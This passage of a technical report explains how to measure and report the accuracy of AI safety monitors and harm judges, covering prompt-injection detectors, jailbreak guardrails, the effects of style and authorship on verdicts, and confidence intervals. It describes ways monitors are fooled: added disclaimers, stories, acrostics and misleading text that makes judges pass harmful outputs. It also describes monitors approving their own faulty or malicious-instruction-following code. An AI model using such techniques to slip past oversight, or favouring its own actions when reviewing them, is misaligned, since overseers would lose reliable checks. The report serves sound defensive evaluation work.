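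Liu compared detectors at a fixed 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of injections in AgentDojo, 57.9% in the customer-service benchmark and 10.4% in BIPIA. Detection also varied with the attacker's goal. In BIPIA, injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of them, but no other detector or judge in that comparison caught more than 39%. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, which slightly favours the detectors.

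The attack family that is hardest for one monitor can be among the easier ones for another. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated household robot. When the monitors read only the text of the instructions, Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 67% of attacks that disguised the request in harmless wording and 15% of those that used automated rewriting. EMBGuard, a monitor designed for robots, missed 35% of the disguised requests and 65% of the automated rewrites.

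Attacks spread over a conversation may be even harder to detect. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard let through 3% of prompts from one suffix family and 21% of machine-evolved templates, but at least 98.5% of multi-turn attacks. Only about 16% of those conversations would have succeeded without a monitor, so most of the misses did no harm.

The error rates of judges that score outputs also need to be broken down by attack. Maple and colleagues' set of automatic judges missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless ones, but they do not give these rates for each attack. They dropped one attack category from the results because of a limitation in the judges, and the human-labelled responses included no examples of two attacks added later. Some of the differences in success between attack families could therefore come from the judges' errors.

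## How to test the effect of output style and of the model that wrote the output

A harmful answer can take the form of a numbered list, a news article or a short story. Some models open with a disclaimer, while others go straight to the instructions. If a judge misses more harm in stories than in lists, the cause may be the style, the content of those particular stories or the model that wrote them. The attack can also contribute, since Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and source model. To separate these causes, an evaluator has to change one and hold the others fixed.

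### Rewriting the same outputs

A paired test compares each output with a restyled version. The evaluator takes outputs that already have reference labels and has a language model rewrite them in a new style. People then label the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, to confirm that the harm is unchanged. The judge scores both versions, and the evaluator compares the two verdicts for each case.

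Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, ran an early test of this kind on four judges released in 2024. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs from a public benchmark and had a model rewrite them as bullet points, as formal news and as stories. Human labels for the rewritten outputs matched the originals in 100%, 99% and 100% of cases. Each cell below shows the miss rate, then the false-positive rate, then Youden's J:

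| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12%, 22%, 0.66 | 14%, 16%, 0.70 | 24%, 20%, 0.56 | 36%, 14%, 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 50%, 10%, 0.40 | 48%, 10%, 0.42 | 52%, 8%, 0.40 | 70%, 4%, 0.26 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4%, 12%, 0.84 | 2%, 12%, 0.86 | 4%, 16%, 0.80 | 2%, 18%, 0.80 |
| WildGuard | 2%, 12%, 0.86 | 2%, 10%, 0.88 | 2%, 10%, 0.88 | 12%, 6%, 0.82 |

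Three of the judges missed more harm in stories, while Llama Guard 3 missed slightly less and raised more false alarms. Rewriting also makes the rewriting model the author of every output. That change alone cannot explain the results, since the same model's bullet-point rewrites hardly affected the judges. An evaluator without such a comparison can have the rewriting model paraphrase each output in its original style as a control.

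The human check confirmed that harmful outputs were still harmful, but not that they were equally harmful. A story might keep the dangerous idea but lose some of the detail, which would move it closer to the line between harmful and harmless, where judges make more mistakes. Asking people to grade severity would show whether this happened.

Eiras and colleagues also found that text added deliberately to mislead a judge could make one of the four pass every harmful output.

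#### A lenient judge or a confused one

A judge that becomes more lenient misses more harm but also raises fewer false alarms, so J changes little. In the storytelling style, WildGuard missed five more harmful outputs and wrongly flagged three fewer harmless ones. Its J fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, which suggests it mostly became more lenient and that a lower threshold might recover much of the lost sensitivity. HarmBench's classifier missed 12 more harmful outputs and wrongly flagged only four fewer harmless ones. Its J fell from 0.66 to 0.50, which suggests it became worse at telling harmful stories from harmless ones.

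J is only a rough guide because it can also change when nothing but the threshold moves. The bell-curve model used earlier for attack families offers a second check. In that model, the distance between the average harmful score and the average harmless score, in standard deviations, is

*d* = Φ⁻¹(*Se*) + Φ⁻¹(*Sp*),

and it stays the same when the threshold moves. For HarmBench's classifier, *d* fell from 1.95 to 1.44, which again points to a real loss. For ShieldGemma, J fell from 0.40 to 0.26 but *d* only from 1.28 to 1.23, so a shifted threshold could explain nearly all its extra misses. For WildGuard, *d* fell from 3.2 to 2.7, which seems to contradict the reading based on J. But the figure of 3.2 depends on a single missed output, and one more miss would have made it 2.9. Fifty harmful outputs are too few to settle the question for such an accurate judge.

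### McNemar's test

The usual way to compare two miss rates treats them as coming from separate sets of cases. In a paired test, both come from the same cases, and only the cases on which the verdict changed carry information about the effect of style. McNemar's test uses just these. If style made no difference, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. The test asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

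*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of changed verdicts, *k* is the number that went in the less common direction, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases from *n*. If the split is exactly even, *p* is 1.

HarmBench's classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful outputs in their original form and 18 as stories. Eiras and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed in each direction, so we can only give a range for *p*. It is lowest if the classifier missed the same 6 and 12 more, which gives 2/2¹², or 0.0005. It is highest if the classifier caught those 6 and missed 18 others. Then *n* is 24, *k* is 6 and *p* is 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation in either case.

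The results for the other judges are less clear. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35, which gives a *p* between 0.002 and 0.15, depending on how many verdicts changed in the opposite direction. WildGuard's rose from 1 to 6, which gives a *p* between 0.06 and 0.13. Testing four judges in three styles also makes 12 comparisons, and at least one *p* below 0.05 is more likely to occur by chance in 12 tests than in one. A simple correction divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.004 here. HarmBench's classifier would pass that limit only if few or no verdicts changed in the opposite direction.

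At least six verdicts must change for *p* to fall below 0.05, even if all the changes go the same way, so a test needs enough outputs to produce that many. If a style reverses 5% of a judge's verdicts, 50 harmful outputs will produce only two or three changes, but 300 will produce about 15.

### Separating style from noise

Some judges change their verdict when they score the same output again. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often each judge's verdicts differed over three scorings before they tested style. They used 300 harmful outputs and 300 refusals from a public benchmark. To test style, they added a short fixed text, such as a disclaimer or a remark about ethics, before or after each output. They left the output itself unchanged, so no harmful content could get lost, as it might in a rewrite.

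The table shows the largest share of correct "harmful" verdicts that any of six added texts reversed, next to the share of outputs on which the judge disagreed with itself:

| Judge | Verdicts reversed by the most effective text | Disagreement with itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general grading prompt | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
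| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The counts imply that GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity fell from 97% to 78% with the most effective text, and Llama Guard 4's from 92% to 81%. DeepSeek's 3.5% reversal rate means little, because its verdicts changed more often than that without any added text. Scoring each output several times and taking the majority verdict would not have helped much, since GPT-4o-mini's reversal rate was still 18.2%. A shorter grading prompt limited to specific, actionable harm helped far more, cutting the rate to 1.7%, although the general prompt already included an instruction to judge content and not tone.

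These large effects come from texts that assert something new, such as an opening refusal that the rest of the output contradicts. This is arguably a change of content, not style. Texts that only altered the tone reversed an average of 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. These rates are several times each judge's rate of disagreement with itself but much smaller than the large effects.

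Counting only reversals of correct verdicts can miss part of a style's effect. When a moralising remark followed the harmful output, Llama Guard 4 reversed none of its correct verdicts but caught 16 harmful outputs it had missed without the remark. McNemar's test detects this because it counts changes in both directions. The results of a paired test should include both counts, since a style that makes a judge stricter also changes its sensitivity.

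Zhou and colleagues had people check 100 of the reversed verdicts. The judge was wrong in 90 of them, and the benchmark's label was wrong in the other 10. Those labels came from a classifier, which had marked outputs containing harmful material as refusals.

### Apologies and agreement with people

Models often apologise when they refuse, so apologies are more common in harmless outputs than in harmful ones. A judge that has learned to treat an apology as a sign of harmlessness can agree well with human labels on ordinary outputs and still miss a harmful output that begins with an apology.

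*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 that pick the safer of two outputs. In some pairs, the outputs were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic version, with a net preference of 97 points (the share of comparisons that version won minus the share it lost). Most of the other judges also chose it more often than the original, but Command R had a net preference of 49 points against it, and Command R Plus was close to neutral.

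The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the two outputs came from different models and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's outputs. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Even a slight preference can decide every comparison when two outputs are otherwise identical, but when their content differs, the content usually determines the result. The 15-point figure is therefore the better guide to errors in an ordinary evaluation, although neither test measures a miss rate.

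Larger judges agreed with human raters more often than smaller ones in most model families, but they were not consistently less sensitive to apologies. Measuring agreement with human labels therefore can't replace a restyling test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried panels of judges. The best panel had three judges, chosen partly because two of them had opposite biases, but it was still sensitive to apologies and to the order of the outputs.

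### How much depends on the judge

The four judges in *Know Thy Judge* reacted differently to stories, which suggests that evaluators have to test each judge separately. A much larger experiment, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), found more agreement among eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. One of them is Jev, the commercial judge that Lee and colleagues used. The models chose the better of two answers to a question, before and after the researchers added a cue that should not matter, such as an emotional tone, an invented citation or a claim that most people preferred one answer.

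The researchers then divided up the variation in how far the cues moved the models' probabilities. The kind of cue accounted for 25% of it, and the combination of cue and question for another 8%. Differences between models in their reactions to particular cues accounted for 6%, and overall differences between models for 1.4%. The format of the request accounted for almost nothing, and 57% was unexplained. The choice of cue therefore mattered much more than the choice among these models. Safety judges may differ more from one another, because five of the eight models belong to the Qwen family and the task was to judge quality, not harm. Changing the format did reverse about 5% of verdicts, but it did so with or without the cues.

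Emotional tone had the strongest effect. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The median accuracy of five ordinary language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 97% to 30%. These figures probably overstate the bias. Both answers in this test were correct and the better one was only clearer, so an angry or fearful rewrite may have removed its advantage. Lukassen and colleagues added no human checks of the rewritten answers, and they acknowledge that only rewrites that kept clarity the same could show how much of the effect is due to tone.

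The effect of a cue also depends on which answer contains it. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised a typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, because the model penalized the citation, while adding one to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. Similarly, a safety test that restyles only harmful outputs can't show whether a judge has become stricter with everything in that style.

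Some output formats hide harm more completely than a change of tone does. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, reports that all seven safety judges it tested missed most harmful acrostics, in which the first letters or characters of the lines spell out the message. Other weaknesses affected only some judges. For example, one passed a faithful translation of a harmful claim, apparently because it treated the request as routine translation, while another flagged it. Evaluators should include translations and encoded text in their tests if users can ask for them.

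### Outputs from different models

The effect of added text in a given style can depend on which model wrote the rest of the output. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the added text that was most effective against GPT-4o-mini reversed 39% of that judge's correct verdicts on outputs from Vicuna-13B and 26% on those from Llama 2 7B, but only 8% on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The most effective text against Llama Guard 4 reversed between 10% and 15%, whichever model wrote the output. GPT-4o-mini would therefore have looked more robust than Llama Guard 4 in a test that used only GPT-4's outputs, but much less robust in one that used only Vicuna-13B's.

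The source model matters in another way for lie detectors, because some of them read its internal activations. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They prompted each model to lie about trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the model's score on a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

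This is encouraging, but it does not show why detection improved. Each model told its own lies, and the researchers trained three of the detectors separately for each model. More capable models may represent lies more clearly, or they may more consistently follow the instruction to lie, which would make the test cases clearer. The trend also applies only to prompted lies. Three of the detectors did much worse on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, but those models all came from two closely related models of 27 billion parameters, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of size.

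### A crossed design

Suppose a judge misses more harm in one model's outputs than in another's. The first model's harmful outputs may be harder for any judge to recognise, or this judge may be unusually lenient towards that model. One judge cannot distinguish the two. In a crossed design, every judge scores the same outputs from every source model. An invented example shows the sensitivity of three models, each judging all three:

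| Judge | Outputs of model A | Outputs of model B | Outputs of model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| Model B | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Model C | 60% | 75% | 70% |

Model A catches 60% of the harm in its own outputs and an average of 82.5% in the others', a gap of 22.5 points. But B and C also find A's outputs difficult. They catch an average of 65% of the harm there and 77.5% in the outputs of B and C, a gap of 12.5 points. The remaining 10 points are specific to A's judgement of itself. The calculation is

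excess = (judge on its own model − judge on other models) − (other judges on that model − other judges on the other models)

Here that is (60 − 82.5) − (65 − 77.5), or −10 points. The subtraction removes the effects of the difficulty of A's outputs and each judge's general strictness, so it doesn't matter that model C catches less harm everywhere. The result is approximate because the other judges' averages include their scores for their own outputs, which may also be biased.

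### Leniency towards a judge's own family

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, proposed that judges miss more harm in outputs from their own model family. They tested this by having four models judge their own outputs and comparing the miss rates with those of RADAR, a panel in which the same four models debate each output. The miss rate was at least 11.4% higher when models judged their own outputs. But the panel judged 97.4% of outputs correctly overall, compared with 84% to 90% for its members judging alone. Any single judge would probably have missed more than the panel, whichever model wrote the outputs, so the comparison does not isolate leniency towards a judge's own model.

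The paper's accuracy figures allow a fairer check, because all four models judged outputs from all four:

| Judge | GPT-5's outputs | Grok-3's outputs | Llama 3.1's outputs | DeepSeek-R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.0% | 89.0% | 94.5% | 89.5% |
| Grok-3 | 82.0% | 84.5% | 94.5% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.0% | 89.5% | 97.5% | 86.5% |

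The judges were right about 85.9% of their own outputs and 87.9% of the other models' outputs. Every judge and every source model counts once in the first average and three times in the second, so differences in the judges' strictness and in the difficulty of each model's outputs cancel out. With 800 outputs, a gap of two points could be due to chance. The gap also comes almost entirely from GPT-5. Without GPT-5 as judge and as source model, the figures are 89.2% and 88.9%.

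Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to select the outputs for this test, keeping only those whose safety it had been uncertain about. Accuracy also combines misses with false alarms, so a lenient judge could make up on harmless outputs for what it lost on harmful ones. These figures are therefore weak evidence for or against leniency.

#### Evidence from newer models

Tests in 2026 have mainly measured whether judges overrate the quality of their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, compared the rank that each judge gave its own model's answer with the average rank from outside judges. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the effect, so explicit labels don't cause it.

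*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, applied the crossed-design calculation described above to scores instead of sensitivities. Two of its three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, also scored their own work. The results differed between the two, and the strictest judge on the panel was markedly less strict with its own work. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second out of nine, while the other judges ranked it fourth. The design could not distinguish favouritism towards a related model from a genuine disagreement about quality.

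Unlike some other studies, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference on average across ten judges, after controlling for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's work. But the judges varied widely, and an average near zero can hide a strong bias in individual judges.

Part of a judge's preference for its own answers may also be justified. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) counts self-preference as harmful only when the competing answer is objectively better. Strong models complicate the comparison because their mistakes can be harder for any judge to notice. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing models of similar ability. Self-preference weakened in some cases but did not disappear, and giving judges more time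 to reason did not reduce it.

A judge that overrates the quality of answers from its own model family may still notice when they are harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested for family leniency in verdicts on harm, using simulated mental health counselling. Its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed on 60.3% of the turns written by GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those written by Gemini 2.5. *MHSafeEval* argues that leniency would have produced higher agreement on GPT-3.5's turns. But if GPT-4o-mini were lenient towards GPT-3.5, it would clear turns that the other judge flagged, which could lower agreement. Agreement rates also do not show which judge flagged more turns. A better test would have compared the share of each model's turns that each judge flagged.

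#### When a model monitors its own actions

The strongest evidence on safety comes from models that check what they have just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept an action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Stating that the model had written it made little difference to the ratings.

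In one coding test, a model's AUROC for telling correct code from faulty code was 0.99 when it rated its code in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. The ratings of faulty code rose more than those of correct code, so changing the threshold would not fully solve the problem. In another setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction.

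The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had. Researchers often test monitors on stored examples from other sources, which would miss most of this effect. A company whose coding agent reviews its own work should therefore test the review on actions the agent has just taken, in the layout it will use in practice. Moving the review to a new conversation removes the cue, but may not remove a preference for the model's own style.

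### Running a crossed test

To measure family leniency in verdicts on harm, an evaluator needs human-labeled outputs from each source model. Every judge reads the same outputs, so adding a judge requires no more labels. The evaluator should calculate the excess leniency separately for harmful and harmless outputs, because a judge that flags fewer of its own family's outputs may be missing harm or avoiding false alarms. Including two models from each company helps show whether a judge is also lenient toward its company's other model.

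Judges can differ greatly in general strictness. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of general reasoning, judges differed by up to 1.10 logits, or a factor of three in the odds of accepting an answer. If the strictest judge accepted half of a set of answers, the most lenient would accept three quarters. Once *GIM* had estimated each judge's strictness from shared cases, any of its five judges could place a model on the same scale with little bias. A new judge has to score some of the same cases before its results are comparable with theirs.

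Some of the apparent difference between judges is noise. With *K* judges and *N* outputs, the method in *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates the true variance in strictness as

average of *g*² − (σ²/*N*) × (*K* − 1)/*K*,

where *g* is the difference between a judge's average score and the average of all judges, and σ² is the variance left over after allowing for the judge and the output. Suppose four judges give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 outputs and σ is 0.4. The noise term is then 0.0012, so four equally strict judges would still appear to differ by a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points.

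If a judge misses more harm in outputs from its own model family, restyling those outputs can help to find the reason. An evaluator can have an unrelated model rewrite them, have people confirm that the harm is unchanged, and repeat the crossed test. If the leniency disappears, the judge was probably responding to a familiar style. If it remains, the judge and the source model may classify the same things as harmful, so the judge passes outputs that the source model did not refuse to write.

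## How to report a monitor's accuracy by group

An evaluator who tests harm categories, attack families, styles and source models separately ends up with dozens of error rates. Other people can apply these to their own mix of cases only if the report gives the results for each group, with the counts behind them. An invented example shows the layout, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Group | Harmful cases flagged | Sensitivity | Harmless cases left unflagged | Specificity |
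|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 188 of 200 | 94% (90–97%) | 196 of 200 | 98% (95–99%) |
| Role-play | 40 of 50 | 80% (67–89%) | 45 of 50 | 90% (79–96%) |
| Translated | 50 of 50 | 100% (93–100%) | 48 of 50 | 96% (87–99%) |
| **All, mixed 4:1:1** | 278 of 300 | 93% (89–95%) | 289 of 300 | 96% (94–98%) |

The last row depends on the case mix, so its label includes the proportions. The report should also include the threshold and the reason for it, for example "0.62, fixed in advance to flag 1% of ordinary traffic", along with the source of the labels, the definition of harm, and whether the annotators could see the monitor's verdicts. The harmless columns matter as much as the harmful ones, partly because anyone who later corrects a count of harm will need both error rates.

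Some recent work comes close to this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tests how well frontier models resist jailbreaks and breaks down its automatic evaluator's errors by risk domain and by model. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) recommends reporting a judge's two error rates for every line of its checklist. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and refused credit for 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the breakdown showed which lines to rewrite.

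### How overall figures mislead

Suppose two developers each test a monitor on their own benchmark, with the same two groups of harmful cases in different proportions:

| | Sensitivity, group 1 | Sensitivity, group 2 | Case mix | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 95% | 60% | 50/50 | 77.5% |
| Monitor B | 90% | 50% | 90/10 | 86.0% |

Monitor B has the higher overall figure, but monitor A is better in both groups. On B's case mix, A would have scored 91.5%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen when buyers compare overall figures from different test sets, and only the results by group reveal it.

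Averaging over several benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. *RePolicy* (2026), which describes a safeguard for AI agents, gives an overall score in which each of six benchmarks counts for one sixth, whatever its size or its share of unsafe cases. The score for each benchmark is F1, which combines sensitivity and precision:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

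F1 depends on prevalence because precision does. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.84 on 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases. On 100 harmful and 900 harmless cases, its F1 is 0.59, although its error rates are the same. Readers cannot work out the monitor's sensitivity from an average of six F1 scores.

High overall agreement with human labels can hide large failures. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a pipeline that decides whether citations written by language models are real. The pipeline agreed with human labels 96% of the time, but that result could not rule out a judge that called every citation real. In a second check of 150 citations, chosen to include more fabrications, the pipeline caught 78% of the 73 fabricated ones (67–86%). It did worst on citations that an automatic verifier had called real and the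 judge never examined, where only 12 of 20 verdicts were correct (39–78%). The sample is small and one person supplied all the labels, but the counts and intervals let readers see how uncertain each figure is.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models that grade jailbreak attempts. Some graders under-reported successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold but passed checks of overall agreement, because the benchmarks consisted mostly of refusals. The paper recommends publishing how often a grader used each label, which takes no extra work.

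Reporting agreement by group helps, but agreement still combines misses and false alarms. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of research integrity, people labelled 200 responses for each of five ways of framing a request. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% of responses overall and agreed least often on covert requests. Agreement alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 missed violations in that group or flagged acceptable responses.

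### What medical standards require

Medical journals have promoted a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests since 2003. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, set out the current version, which has 30 items, and warn that sensitivity and specificity are "not fixed test properties". For tests that use AI, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or modified 18 items. Readers who want to judge a published study can use a separate tool, which Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2011) presented in *QUADAS-2*. Many of the requirements concern case mix:

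| Standard | Requirement in medicine | Equivalent for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015, items 6–8 | Who was eligible, and how, where and when researchers found them | Which logs, benchmarks or attack tools supplied the cases |
| STARD 2015, item 9 | Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series | Whether cases are a random sample of traffic or a selection |
| STARD 2015, item 12a | Thresholds, and whether researchers fixed them in advance | The same |
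| STARD 2015, item 17 | Analyses of how accuracy varies, planned or exploratory | Results by group, and when evaluators chose the groups |
| STARD 2015, item 18 | Intended sample size and the reason for it | Planned number of harmful and harmless cases per group |
| STARD 2015, item 21a | Severity of disease among the sick | How flagrant the harmful cases are |
| STARD 2015, item 21b | Other conditions among people without the disease | How many harmless cases resemble harmful ones |
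| STARD 2015, items 23–24 | Test results set against the reference standard, and estimates with their precision | Counts and intervals for every group |
| STARD-AI, item 25 | Characteristics of the training, validation and test sets | Which harms and attacks appear in each set |
| STARD-AI, item 28 | Whether the data match the population the test is for | Whether the test mix matches the expected use |

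The questions in the *Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2 (QUADAS-2) checklist* include whether the researchers took a random or consecutive sample and avoided a case-control design and inappropriate exclusions. A benchmark that pairs obviously harmful requests with everyday chat, or drops every case its annotators disagreed about, would do badly on these questions. A successor, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now assess the risk of bias for each estimate instead of for the whole study. This suits monitor studies because one paper can contain a sound estimate for one attack family and a poor one for another.

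AI evaluations usually omit severity (item 21a), the make-up of the harmless cases (21b), the reason for the sample size (18) and how well the test matches expected use (STARD-AI item 28). Most of the studies described so far used a yes-or-no label, though Giakoumoglou and colleagues graded how harmful each image was. Evaluations often omit intervals too. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticizes evaluations that use judges for the same omission.

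AI researchers' own proposed reporting templates do not fully close this gap. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use language models as judges. The questions cover how the user built the test set, whether it includes hard cases and whether the results are broken down, but none asks for sensitivity or specificity. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has an item on judges that asks how the evaluator tested reliability or bias against independent checks, but a single agreement figure would be enough to answer it.

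A checklist alone won't ensure complete reporting. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. One research team filled out *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* but left the entries for sample size and error analysis blank.

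### Groups with few cases

The monitor in the first table caught all 50 translated requests, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 7.1%. At that rate, it would catch all 50 by luck 2.5% of the time, which is the cut-off for a two-sided 95% exact interval. With no misses in *n* cases, the upper limit for the miss rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

Bringing the limit down to 5% takes 72 cases without a miss, and 1% takes 368.

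Two common methods fail badly here. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 100% to 100% when there are no misses. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws cases from the sample, gives the same result because it has no misses to draw. Arawjo simulated many methods on small evaluations and advises against the bootstrap below 100 cases. For a single rate, the recommended method is the Wilson interval:

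[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured rate and *z* is 1.96. The intervals in the first table come from this formula, and for 50 out of 50 it agrees with the exact method.

Both methods assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 50 translated requests are ten requests in five languages each, and the monitor gives the same result for every version of a request. There are then effectively only ten cases, and the upper limit for the miss rate rises from 7.1% to 31%. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests monitors on written reasoning, each question appears three times with answers from different models. Treating the three as independent would have made the intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions instead of single cases, as Zhu did. But Zhu had only 13 questions, so the bootstrap's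 weakness in small samples may affect those intervals.

Some groups are too small for any interval to be useful. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports a human check of 200 responses spread over many harm categories, and acknowledges that most categories had too few responses for a reliable estimate of the judge's accuracy. Stating that a group is too small is better than printing percentages based on four or five cases.

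### Picking out the worst group

The group with the lowest measured sensitivity, which readers naturally look for, can be last by chance, as in the earlier example of ten equally good categories. The more groups a report contains, the lower the worst figure is likely to be by chance.

One remedy is to widen the intervals so that all of them are likely to be right at once. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for families of comparisons. To be 95% confident in 20 independent intervals together, each must have a confidence level of 0.95^(1/20), or 99.7%. For a group with 35 of 50 cases caught, the interval widens from 56–81% to 49–85%. If the evaluator can collect more data, a better remedy is to test the worst group again on fresh cases and report the second result, because bad luck in the first test cannot affect it.

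Researchers can also reasonably make no claim about differences between groups. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two people labelled 1,200 outputs from 15 models to check the main judge. The judge was 88.0% accurate overall (85.3–90.5%) and 84% accurate on each of two sets of jailbreak prompts. Its accuracy also varied between the 15 models, but the intervals overlapped and the researchers had not planned to test for such differences, so they drew no conclusion.

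### Partial pooling

Separate estimates for many small groups tend to exaggerate the differences between them. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, follows advice from the statisticians Gelman, Hill and Yajima to estimate related groups jointly and pull each one towards the average. This is partial pooling. In its simplest form,

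pooled estimate = γ × group's own rate + (1 − γ) × average of all groups, with γ = σ²/(σ² + *d*).

Here σ² is the variance of the true rates between groups and *d* is the sampling variance of the group's own rate. Suppose average sensitivity is 80% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, so σ² is 0.01. In one group, the monitor catches 5 of 10 cases. Calculated from the average rate, *d* is 0.8 × 0.2/10, or 0.016, which makes γ 0.38 and the pooled estimate 68%. If the monitor had caught 100 of 200 cases, γ would be 0.93 and the estimate 52%. The more cases a group has, the closer its pooled estimate is to its own rate.

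Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested this on data where they knew the right answers. They estimated one model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 labels each. Pooling the estimates towards a common average barely reduced the typical error of 8.2 points. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used earlier models' success rates on each question and the grouping of task types into benchmarks. In a second dataset, of users' ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, their preferred method cut the average width of the intervals from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of groups with the least data.

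They measured accuracy and satisfaction, but the method can also apply to sensitivity because it needs only a rate and its variance for each group. For a monitor, the extra information could be a second judge's scores. But pooling cannot correct a biased choice of cases. When Kawano and colleagues sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of others and did not adjust for this in the analysis, the error persisted as the sample grew.

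Partial pooling can hide a new attack that defeats the monitor. It improves estimates on average by assuming that the groups resemble one another, but a new attack may resemble nothing else in the test. If the monitor catches none of ten such attacks, the pooled estimate in the example above is still 49%. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts next to the pooled figures.

### Several case features at once

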